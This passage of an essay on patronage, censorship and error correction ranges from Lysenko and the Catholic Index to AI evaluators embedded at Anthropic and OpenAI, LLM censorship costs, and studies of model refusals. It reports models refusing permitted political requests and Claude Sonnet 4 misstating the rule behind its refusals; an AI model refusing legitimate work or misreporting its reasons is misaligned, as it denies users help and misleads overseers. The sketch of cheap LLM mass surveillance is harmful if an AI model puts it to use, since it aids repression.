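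Two historians of science dispute the idea of a medieval decline. George Saliba, in *Islamic Science and the Making of the European Renaissance* (2007), points to important astronomy long after the Revival began. In the fourteenth century Ibn al-Shatir, the timekeeper at the great mosque of Damascus, devised a model of the moon's motion mathematically the same as the one Copernicus later used. Saliba also suspects that Western scholars have neglected later Islamic scientists, which would make any count drop artificially. Many religious scholars also did science, so records may list them only as jurists. Sonja Brentjes, in *Teaching and Learning the Sciences in Islamicate Societies* (2018), also uses later scientific work to argue that madrasas did not reduce scientific activity.

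Chaney answers that the decline also appears in the biographical dictionaries, many of which Muslim authors compiled centuries ago, and that it becomes statistically clear earlier there than in the modern library data. In both sources, the share of scientists in the 1400s was about a third of its level before 1000. Books on mathematics and medicine declined too. As for the jurists, the sources do record people who were both scientists and religious authorities. He found that about 7% of scientists who died before 1000 were also recorded as religious authorities, compared with about 60% in the 1400s.

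His reply to the charge of Western neglect is convincing. Chaney reads the 60% figure as a sign that religious leaders increasingly confined science to ends they approved of, but it fits equally well with Brentjes's view that religious institutions had become the main patrons of the science that remained. Saliba and Chaney could also both be right, if the number of scientists fell while the best of them did better work than before.

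It is harder to settle whether the madrasas caused the decline. Across 80 cities, Chaney found no significant fall in the share of scientists before the first madrasa opened. The decline also started in the eastern regions, where the Revival came first, and it began more than a century before the Mongol invasions that historians often blame. In the west, the decline became significant only in the 1400s. But by then Christian armies had conquered all of Islamic Spain except Granada, and few western authors had madrasa posts even at the end of the period.

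If Chaney is right, having many patrons is not enough when they all support the same kind of scholar. A scholar who disliked one sultan could move to another's territory, but he would increasingly find the same kind of college there, hiring the same kind of lawyer.

### One employer for every biologist

The Soviet Union went further, because the state owned every university, journal and research station. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko rejected genetics, believed plants could pass on changes they acquired from their surroundings, and promised the government quick gains in harvests. His most eminent opponent, the plant geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, died in prison in 1943. Other geneticists kept their posts and continued to criticize Lysenko until the summer of 1948.

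That August, at a meeting of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences, Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report, which Stalin had edited. Three of Lysenko's critics recanted the same day. In the following weeks the ministry of higher education purged university departments, and the Academy of Sciences closed the laboratory of the geneticist Nikolai Dubinin. Ivan Schmalhausen, a leading evolutionary biologist, lost his chair at Moscow University. Iosif Rapoport refused to recant and lost his party membership and his job.

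A Soviet geneticist dismissed for his views in 1948 could not leave the country and could apply only to other branches of the state that had dismissed him, while an American professor in the same position could apply to another university. The Soviet case does not isolate the effect of employment, because the geneticists also knew that Nikolai Vavilov had died in prison. Nobody can say how many recanted to keep their salaries and how many to avoid prison.

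Even the Soviet state was not quite a single patron. Its nuclear programme needed research on how radiation affects living things, and the secret police let one of their prisoners, the geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Resovsky, do that research at a closed laboratory in the Urals. After Stalin died, physicists with enough prestige to be left alone sheltered other geneticists. Lysenko lost control of the Institute of Genetics only in 1965, after Nikita Khrushchev, who had also backed him, fell from power.

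### How advertising freed American newspapers

For much of the nineteenth century, most American newspapers effectively belonged to a political party. Politicians financed them, and the party in office gave its own papers government printing contracts. *The Rise of the Fourth Estate* (Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, 2006) found that 11% of daily newspapers in cities described themselves as independent in 1870, and 62% did in 1920.

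Gentzkow and his colleagues attribute the change mainly to technology. Cheaper paper and faster presses let a newspaper sell many more copies at a low price, and advertisers paid to reach that large audience. Partisanship became expensive, because a paper that abused one party's voters lost readers and therefore advertising. They compared reporting on two corruption scandals, Crédit Mobilier in the 1870s and Teapot Dome in the 1920s, and found much less bias and loaded language in coverage of the second. They suggest that better reporting helped to reduce corruption, but this is a hypothesis, since many other things changed in those fifty years.

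Papers could also label themselves "independent". Maria Petrova's *Newspapers and Parties* (2011) provides better evidence on cause by comparing different places. She found that nineteenth-century papers were more likely to be independent where advertising paid better, and that new papers were more likely to start out independent there. But people in a booming town might have had less patience with parties as well as more advertising, so Petrova also used differences in advertising rates that came from local rules on outdoor advertising and newspaper distribution. A ban on billboards, for example, pushes advertisers towards newspapers but has no obvious effect on politics. She found the same result using these differences.

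Advertisers are patrons too, and a large one can expect favours. *Cigarette Advertising and Magazine Coverage of the Hazards of Smoking* (Warner et al., 1992) studied 99 American magazines over about 25 years. In a given year, magazines without cigarette advertisements had an 11.9% chance of publishing an article on the risks of smoking, compared with 8.3% for magazines that carried them. Among women's magazines, the figures were 11.1% and 5.0%. A newspaper with hundreds of small advertisers can risk offending any one of them, but it could offend most of them at once by writing about a product they all sell.

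### What AI answers do to that income

Most of this money was gone before AI arrived. American newspapers earned about $49 billion from advertising in 2005 and less than $10 billion in 2020, by the Pew Research Center's estimates, because advertisers moved to search engines and social media. Publishers adapted partly by finding readers through those services. AI answers now threaten that source of readers, because people can get the information they were looking for without visiting the site it came from.

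Pew followed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google put an AI summary above its results, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They clicked on a link inside the summary in about 1% of visits where one appeared. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of search, and some of those searches may never have led to many clicks.

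Wikipedia depends on donors and volunteers, and it finds both among its visitors. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, reported in October 2025 that people had viewed about 8% fewer pages over the previous few months than a year earlier. It attributed the decline to both AI answers and young people's preference for video.

The strongest evidence concerns Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs, 2024) compared it with Russian and Chinese forums, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where the first version of ChatGPT was of little help. Within six months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about a quarter relative to those forums. Its contributors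 earn a reputation among other programmers by answering in public, much as David's mathematicians did. When a programmer asks a language model in private, contributors have no chance to earn reputation by answering, and nobody else sees or corrects the model's answer.

All these measurements are more than a year old, and models have improved greatly since, so the effects today are probably larger. How much they matter for error correction depends on which kinds of writing disappear. Nobody loses anything if a model replaces another article on how to boil an egg. But a local reporter can attend a council meeting and notice that the contract went to the mayor's brother. A model can't do that work, and if the local paper closes, it will have no report of the meeting to summarize.

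AI companies pay some publishers. In 2024 News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, agreed to license its articles to OpenAI in a deal the Journal valued at more than $250 million over five years. In 2025 the Journal reported that Amazon would pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. Each year's payment is about 1% or less of that publisher's annual revenue, too little to buy much deference. The Times was suing OpenAI when it made the Amazon deal. David's model predicts this kind of freedom when there are several buyers.

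Everyone else fares worse in the model. Galileo could bargain because no other court mathematician had found moons around Jupiter. An AI company can easily substitute one regional newspaper for another, so it can pay any one of them little or nothing. Subscriptions are a better source of independence, since no single reader matters much. The Times has more than 12 million subscribers, but few papers have nearly as many, and subscribers pay for what interests them, which may not include reporting on the local council.

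### AI companies as patrons of research

AI research already depends heavily on the companies that sell AI. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, 2023) reports that about 70% of new PhDs in AI took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, 2021) found that more than half of the computer scientists at four leading North American universities whose funding could be traced had taken money from large technology companies. Neither study shows that company money changed anyone's conclusions, and some of that money paid for useful criticism. In medicine, where researchers have had longer to check for such an effect, the review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Andreas Lundh and colleagues, 2017) found that studies paid for by manufacturers were about a third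 more likely to reach favourable conclusions.

David's distinction between useful and ornamental knowledge fits the companies' own laboratories. In the 2010s, technology firms let their researchers publish freely, partly because famous papers attracted talented people. As the results became more commercially valuable, the firms grew more secretive. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that left out the model's size and how the company had trained it, citing competition and safety. Companies still compete for researchers and pay them well, but they allow them less freedom to publish than a prince allowed his astronomer, because each company now loses something when its rivals read its papers.

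AI also makes it much cheaper to do research without a patron. Suppose a reporter obtains 10,000 pages of a company's records. At two minutes a page, reading them takes more than eight working weeks, which an editor has to pay for before knowing whether there is a story. A language model can go through them in an afternoon and pick out the pages worth reading. A retired engineer or an unpaid graduate student can now attempt work that used to need a grant. This could matter more than the loss of publishers' income, because it helps people no patron would have chosen.

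Cheap analysis doesn't help a critic who can't get the facts, such as a reporter who is refused the records. The most important facts about AI systems are inside the companies that build them. Independent researchers also depend on those companies for their tools, unless they can manage with open-weight models.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026 some AI companies began to give outside evaluators access. Anthropic started with the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither was available yet.

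Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, is more independent. Anthropic states in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. The Ukrainian journalist Dmytro Sizov (2026) reports the main terms of the arrangement. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require cuts in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model design, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified.

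METR published two reports on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Anthropic could cut any non-public information from these reports, not just narrow categories of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed the cuts at information that could speed up other developers.

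METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and did disagree with its host. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Outsiders cannot check the evidence behind either judgment, so they have to rely on METR's reputation, as a duke relied on what other mathematicians thought of Galileo.

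OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff get six weeks of access and take no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, decides on each request for more access, and can ask for cuts before publication. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it may report which requests OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version of the report.

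Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, in which six people spent four months inside OpenAI. Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), bar OpenAI from demanding that a finding be cut simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

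Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Employees know where the problems are, and an evaluator who sees only what she asks for may not know what to ask. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to give deeper access over time. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement falls well short of Altman's promise but is glad to have it because nobody forced OpenAI to do anything.

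David's model explains why companies volunteer to be evaluated. The public cannot judge whether an AI model is safe, so a company gains from the approval of somebody with a reputation for judging well, and an evaluator keeps that reputation only by publishing. Competition among patrons helps the evaluator. METR, for example, is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither can end its work alone. The parallel with Galileo breaks down in one important way, because his patrons paid him to judge the heavens, while an AI company admits evaluators to judge the company itself. A harsh report may drive away customers or bring regulation. The company can respond by inviting a gentler evaluator next year, so it benefits when evaluators compete for access.

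Anthropic has compared its arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. A bank cannot refuse those examiners, but American banks have sometimes been able to choose which regulator sends them. In 2007 Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, changed its legal status and came under the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. Within a year Countrywide was in such trouble that it had to sell itself to Bank of America, and Congress later abolished the office.

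An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much auditors' honesty depends on the terms of their work. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial, run with the regulator, that changed this for a random group of factories. Auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a common fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it cannot show how much the common fund achieved on its own. Anthropic's preference for pooled funding covers only the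 money, whereas the factories in Gujarat also lost the right to choose their auditors.

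## Censorship and self-censorship

A patron who dislikes a book can only stop paying for it, but a censor can ban it and punish anyone who writes, prints or keeps it. A ban stops readers from testing or building on ideas that have already been written down. The threat of punishment can also cause *self-censorship*, which means withholding an idea, or never developing it, because of the expected penalty. For example, students who see astronomers punished may study law instead. The effects of self-censorship may outlast the ban. If people avoid a subject for three generations, there may be nobody left who can understand the banned books when they become available again.

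### The Index of forbidden books

Catholic Europe after the Reformation is the best-documented case. The University of Paris published a list of forbidden books in 1544, several other Catholic authorities followed, and Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman *Index* in 1559. The 1564 version condemned everything by some authors, including anything they might write later. It also condemned particular books by Catholics and various anonymous works. Anyone who kept a forbidden book risked excommunication and the loss of property. The Church published the last edition in 1948.

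Censorship extended well beyond theology. Senior churchmen had encouraged Copernicus to publish his theory that the earth moves, but in 1616, seventy-three years after the book came out, the Church suspended it pending corrections. The Roman mathematician Michelangelo Ricci (1619–1682) gave up mathematics for canon (church) law and became an authority on it. Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, mention him as an example of talented people moving to safer fields. But Ricci died a cardinal, so ambition may explain his choice just as well as fear does. Most individual cases are similarly ambiguous.

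### What the Index cost Italy

Blasutto and de la Croix therefore looked at many careers at once. They listed scholars who belonged to Italian universities or academies between 1400 and 1750, checked which of them the Church put on the Index, and counted each one's publications in WorldCat, a combined catalogue of thousands of libraries. The count includes later editions and covers 2,944 Italian scholars with at least one publication.

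| | 1400–69 | 1470–1539 | 1540–1609 | 1610–79 | 1680–1749 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median publications per scholar, Italy | 72 | 93 | 73 | 40 | 27 |
| Median publications per scholar, Europe | 27 | 53 | 61 | 59 | 51 |
| Share of Italian scholars on the Index | 7% | 11% | 8% | 7% | 5% |

Italy led Europe until the sixteenth century and then fell behind. At first, the Church's Index of Forbidden Books mostly listed the most widely published authors. The median censored author from 1470–1539, a period the Church censored retrospectively, has about 1,200 publications in today's catalogues, thirteen times the median for all Italian scholars. For 1680–1749, the median censored author has about 170, six times the general median. Perhaps the most gifted people had moved to safe subjects by then, or the Church had changed its targets. The counts fit either explanation, so Blasutto and de la Croix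 built a model to distinguish between them.

In the model, every book is either conformist or non-conformist. Each new generation reads a sample of the books in print. An author takes the best ideas he finds of each kind, adds his own, and drafts one book of each kind. A printer then publishes whichever he expects to be worth more. When non-conformist books are common, readers are more likely to come across an excellent one, so the next non-conformist books are better and printers choose them more often. Conformist books can become more common in the same way. The censor removes a fixed fraction of the non-conformist books before anyone reads them.

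If *r* is the ratio of non-conformist to conformist authors in one generation, and *β* is the fraction of non-conformist books that the censor removes, the equations reduce to:

*r* in the next generation = (1 − *β*) × *r*²

Blasutto and de la Croix estimate *β* at 18% and the share of non-conformist authors in 1470–1539 at 52%. Starting from 51.5%, which rounds to their figure, the share falls to 48%, then 41%, then 29% in 1680–1749. With no censor, it rises to 53%, 56% and 62% over the same periods. A censor who misses about four books out of five can therefore change a country's intellectual life over two centuries, because squaring the ratio magnifies small differences.

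The result depends heavily on the share of Italian authors who were non-conformist at the start. In the model, the tipping point for that share is 50% without censorship and 55% with 18% censorship, and Italy's estimated 52% lies between the two. A starting share of 56% would have risen to 63% despite the censors, while 48% would have fallen to about 35% even without them. Nobody counted non-conformist authors in 1500, so Blasutto and de la Croix infer their share, and the 18%, from the number of scholars on the Index and the pattern of publications.

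They conclude that without censorship, average log publications per scholar would have been 43% higher in 1680–1749. Because the increase is on a logarithmic scale, it would take a typical scholar from about 30 publications to about 130, slightly above the British figure for the same years. Their alternative versions give increases from 27% to 59%. By comparison, they estimate that the same average would have been 12% higher if Italian incomes had not fallen.

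Blasutto and de la Croix attribute half of the loss to talent moving to conformist subjects and half to the missing books. The split is partly a convention, because they divide the overlap between the two effects in proportion. Calculated separately, the effects come to 83% and 68% of the total. In the main version of the model, authors publish conformist books because good non-conformist ones have become scarce. Only one of the alternative versions includes fear of the Inquisition, so the main estimate leaves out much of what people usually mean by self-censorship.

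The model roughly reproduces the gap in output between censored and other authors, which Blasutto and de la Croix had not used to fit it. They also ran it for Britain with a lower starting point and no censorship, and the result came close to Britain's actual rise. But England licensed books before publication for much of that time, which weakens this second test. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

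Sascha Becker, Francisco Pino and Jordi Vidal-Robert support that direction without dividing authors into two groups. For *Freedom of the Press?* (2021), they digitized the lists of forbidden books, including where each was printed, and found that censorship reduced the printing of banned authors' work, as the Church intended, but also slowed the spread of knowledge and the growth of cities. The effect on growth is harder to establish than the effect on printing because cities that printed many banned books already differed from other cities.

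### Licensed readers and smugglers

Enforcement was incomplete, partly because the Church itself allowed exceptions. The Index of 1559 banned books by Protestants even when they had nothing to do with religion. *Forbidden Knowledge* (Marcus, 2020) explains that this deprived Italian doctors of the best editions of Galen and the best guides to medicinal plants, many of them by Protestants such as Leonhart Fuchs. Doctors complained that they couldn't do their work, and the Church gradually relaxed the ban. It allowed owners to keep many books after deleting the offending passages, and it licensed individual professionals to read others.

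The deletions could be petty. In one copy of a medical bibliography, a censor following the Spanish Index of 1612 crossed out the word "useful" in a description of Fuchs's work. Licences were also a nuisance. When the professor Girolamo Mercuriale moved from Bologna to Pisa in 1595, he needed permission to take his library with him. Some doctors smuggled books instead of seeking permission, and Venetian booksellers hid banned stock under their benches or threw it into a canal when an inquisitor approached.

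The Index still left Italians able to correct errors in some fields. In 1668 the physician Francesco Redi published experiments showing that maggots in rotting meat come from flies' eggs, which corrected a belief that went back to the ancient Greeks. Redi had a licence from the Inquisition, and by 1670 he could joke to Leopoldo de' Medici that he would have done worse than Adam if God had forbidden books in Eden instead of fruit.

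The licences went mainly to learned professionals who could argue that their work was useful, and religious books stayed off limits. This allowed doctors to correct Galen, but a miller who had doubts about creation could not get a licence to read about them. The Inquisition burned one such miller, Menocchio. The authorities also learned from licence applications who wanted to read what, which probably made licensed readers more careful about what they published, though few would have written down that reason.

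### The Qing literary inquisition

The Qing emperors were Manchus who conquered China in the seventeenth century, and they punished writing that seemed to question their right to rule. In 1663 they executed about seventy people over an unauthorized history of the previous dynasty, including men who had printed or sold it. In the 1770s the Qianlong emperor gathered books from all over the empire for an imperial library, and used the search to find hostile ones. Officials banned or destroyed between 2,000 and 3,000 works.

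Nobody could be sure what counted as hostile. Wang Xihou, a provincial scholar, compiled a dictionary and pointed out faults in the official one, which the emperor's grandfather had commissioned. He also printed the personal names of emperors in full, which was taboo. A local enemy denounced him. The provincial governor proposed stripping Wang of his degree, but the emperor had Wang executed in 1777 and punished the governor for leniency. This taught other governors to err on the side of severity. Wang was right about the dictionary, and in 1831 scholars ordered by a later emperor to review it corrected more than 2,500 mistakes.

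Mark Koyama and Melanie Meng Xue tried to measure the wider effect in *The Literary Inquisition* (2015) by comparing places where the state persecuted scholars with similar places where it did not. Fewer people sat the civil service examinations after a persecution, and they estimate that literacy in the affected prefectures was still two to four percentage points lower in the early twentieth century. In a later paper, *Autocratic Rule and Social Capital*, they found that the number of local charities fell by more than a third. Charities are one of the places where neighbours learn that they share a complaint, and people seem to have withdrawn from organized public life as well as from dangerous subjects.

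The short-run falls are more convincing evidence than the literacy estimate because they follow soon after the persecutions. The literacy estimate spans more than a century, during which the Taiping civil war devastated the lower Yangzi, where many of the persecuted scholars had lived.

Many of the best scholars in eighteenth-century China worked on dating and correcting ancient texts. Chinese historians have often blamed Qianlong's literary inquisition for pushing them into this work. In *From Philosophy to Philology* (1984), Benjamin Elman attributes the shift more to scholars' own dissatisfaction with earlier philosophy. One of the movement's greatest achievements supports his view, since Yan Ruoqu, who showed that parts of the classic *Book of Documents* were forgeries, died in 1704, decades before the inquisition. These scholars corrected a great many errors, but few that mattered to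 how the emperor governed.

### England after licensing lapsed

England's Parliament twice let its press licensing law lapse, and pamphlets and newspapers multiplied both times. Under the law, passed in 1662, printers needed a licence before publishing and could work only in London, York and the two universities. Parliament let it lapse in 1679, revived it in 1685 and let it lapse for good in 1695. Within months of the 1695 lapse, London had three new newspapers that lasted. Norwich had a paper by 1701, and London had a daily by 1702.

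Such a quick revival fits Popper's picture of censorship better than Deutsch's. It doesn't refute Deutsch, because English censorship was incomplete and people had argued openly in pamphlets during the civil war only fifty years before. A revival might have taken much longer in a society where nobody remembered open argument.

The House of Commons ended press licensing mainly because of practical grievances, not a belief in a free press. In a list of reasons that drew on a memorandum by the philosopher John Locke, it objected, for instance, that the licensing act protected the London booksellers' monopoly and that imported books spoiled in the customs house while they waited for inspection. Later bills to restore licensing failed, partly because the parties could not agree on who should control it.

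Writers and printers still faced severe punishment. Daniel Defoe stood in the pillory in 1703 for a satire on religious intolerance, and in 1719 the government hanged a young printer, John Matthews, for a pamphlet supporting the exiled Stuarts. But a licenser could quietly stop a book before anyone had read it, while a prosecutor had to act in public, after copies had sold, and persuade a jury. Punishment after publication still frightens authors, but it lets at least some readers judge the argument first.

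### The cost of reading everything

Licensing was workable partly because England had few printers. A modern government that wants to check what its people write faces billions of messages a day. Until recently, software could search these for forbidden words but could not interpret their meaning, so users evaded it with puns and allusions, and human censors could read only a small part of what the software missed.

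Suppose a country has 50 million adults who each write forty short messages a day, or about 750 words per person. At 250 words a minute, reading them all would take more than 300,000 full-time censors, whose wages would total about $3 billion a year at $10,000 each. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word, and these messages would amount to about 50 billion tokens a day. OpenAI launched GPT-5 nano, a small model, in August 2025 at five cents per million tokens read. At that price, reading everything would cost $2,500 a day. Adding the instructions and the model's output might double this, to less than $2 million a year. A model of the same ability probably costs less today.

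Accuracy is a bigger obstacle than price. Suppose that one message in 10,000 is subversive and that the model catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would then flag about 20 million messages a day, and 99% of the flags would be mistakes. A government could pass the flagged messages to a better model. Even if that model cost a hundred times as much per token, checking 1% of the messages would cost about the same as the first model's reading of all of them. Or the censors could delete everything the first model flagged. As Wang Xihou's case suggests, mistakes can even help a censor, because people who are unsure what is forbidden censor themselves more.

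In March 2025 TechCrunch described a leaked collection of 133,000 examples, apparently for a Chinese system that used a language model to flag sensitive writing. One example was a complaint about police extorting money from business owners. Another commented on how quickly power fades by using an old saying, "when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter," which a search for forbidden words would have missed.

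A government that can easily read what people write can also punish them more mildly. If officials notice one critical remark in a thousand and the penalty is ten years in prison, the average penalty per remark is about 3.7 days in prison. A government that notices every remark could deter people who weigh only the average penalty with four days' detention, or perhaps a lost promotion. The Qing executed whole groups of people partly because they caught so few offenders. Mild and certain penalties also create fewer martyrs.

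A platform can also check a post before anyone sees it, as licensing did for print, but without the delays that English merchants and members of Parliament complained about. Avoiding those delays matters more than saving on wages, because inconvenience to people with no interest in free speech helped end licensing in 1695. A government still can't read encrypted messages unless it controls the phone or the app, and it still needs people to carry out the punishments. It may also prefer to let some complaints through because they are useful to it.

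### What language models refuse to write

Many people now draft their writing with a language model, so the model's developer can influence a text before there is anything to censor. Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and exclude content that harms the nation's image. Services that could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment before release.

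Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, a hundred times each. They took the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The refusal rates of the five American models ranged from 0% to 2.8%.

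DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. A false answer can do more harm than a refusal, because a refusal shows the reader that something is missing.

Pan and Xu think that regulation is an important cause of the gap between Chinese and American models. The gap was much smaller on thirty less sensitive topics, so a general lack of ability cannot explain it. Asking in English made less difference than switching to an American model, so Chinese-language training data cannot explain all of it either. ChatGLM refused least often of the Chinese models and was the only one released before the rules took effect. But one model is weak evidence, and Pan and Xu say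 they have not proved causation. Seven of the nine models they tested date from 2023 and the other two from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

These refusals can directly block error correction. *DeepSeek for healthcare* reports that DeepSeek, when asked about the Chinese government's past public health failures, recommended focusing on the country's "positive achievements and continuous improvements". A health official trying not to repeat the mistakes of early 2020, when the authorities played down the new coronavirus and restricted what doctors could say, would learn nothing from that answer.

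American models also refuse some political requests, and they refuse more often when the request is about a place where the law punishes criticism. Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes tests of ten models from six companies, run from Australia in March 2026. The researchers asked for protest flyers and satirical verses about leaders and institutions in five places that enforce laws against such criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of requests about the others.

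Refusal rates varied widely between models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% and 16%, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% and 0%, and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused nothing. The report's figures for the Google, DeepSeek and some OpenAI models are harder to use. According to its text, Google's Gemini 3 Flash never refused these requests, but in its table on Taiwan the same model refused a quarter of them. Claude Sonnet 4 produced all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping. When it refused a flyer against Turkey's president, it cited a rule covering any political figure "regardless of country". It cannot have been following such a rule, since it produced the flyers against Trump and Charles. The Board warns that models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable.

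The Oversight Board could not establish the cause. Developers may have trained their models to avoid putting users in danger, which would be reasonable for a user in Bangkok, where insulting the king can mean years in prison. But Thai law then also limits what a user in Melbourne can get help with. A printer in Leiden, by contrast, did not enforce the French king's rules on his Dutch customers. Taiwan complicates the legal explanation, because it protects free speech but Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. The model may have learned which subjects cause trouble, regardless of their legal status.

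The Board used only two such requests, both in English, and companies have since replaced several of the models. It also found no difference between the two groups of places in how often models refused to give political opinions. Refusals would do more harm if the same models were built into every word processor, office assistant and search engine, because most users would never learn why a certain kind of sentence was hard to produce.

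### State media in the training data

Censorship can also affect models whose developers do not want it. Models learn from text on the web, and governments control much of that text in some languages. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines six studies to trace this influence, because none would be convincing alone.

Waight and colleagues began with CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That is 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. To test whether commercial models had learned from such text, the researchers gave them the first ten words of distinctive phrases from state-coordinated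 news. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for typical phrases from the Chinese web.

In the third study, Waight and colleagues tested the causal effect of training data by further training Llama 2, an open-weight model, on different kinds of Chinese text and then prompting it with questions about Chinese politics. After training on only 6,400 scripted news articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Ordinary articles from state-controlled media, on the same topics and from the same dates, had a weaker effect. The original model described China as an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it described China as a democracy. Llama 2's original training data contained little Chinese, so each article probably had more effect than it would on a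 commercial model.

The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they compared the models' answers in different languages. Nine research assistants read pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, without knowing which was which, and found the answer to the Chinese version of a question more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. On questions that were not about China, they chose the Chinese version about half the time, as they would by chance. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions people had asked online. The sixth covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in its language favoured its government, compared with their answers in English.

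A gap between languages could have causes other than state media. People who write in Chinese may think better of their government than people who write about it in English, even without any pressure, and English-language coverage may be too hostile. The retraining experiment is strong evidence that state media have some effect, but it cannot show how much of the gap in commercial models comes from them. Waight and colleagues acknowledge this and believe the influence so far has been unintentional. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* reports the same pattern across 38 countries in GPT-5.5, a newer model than those in the original study.

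Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted pages from state-owned and state-funded media in another large collection of web text. Within English-language state media, the share from outlets under government control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, mostly because independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, fell from 0.22% of all English pages to 0.01%. Controlled outlets grew only slightly, from about 0.14% of all English pages to 0.18%. State media of every kind made up 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025.

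Li and colleagues attribute the recent fall to publishers blocking the programs that collect text for AI companies. Publishers have good reason to block them, because AI answers take away their readers. A government that wants foreigners to absorb its views has no such reason, so its news stays free to copy while the outlets best able to contradict it are disappearing from the data.

State media matter most in languages with little other text. They supply 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones, but only 0.2% of Chinese ones. The Chinese figure is consistent with the 1.64% of Chinese documents in CulturaX that match official text, because only about 12% of those matches, or 0.2% of all the Chinese documents, came from known government or news sites. The rest were on other sites, often as copies, so a developer who excluded every official site might still leave most of the official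 text in.

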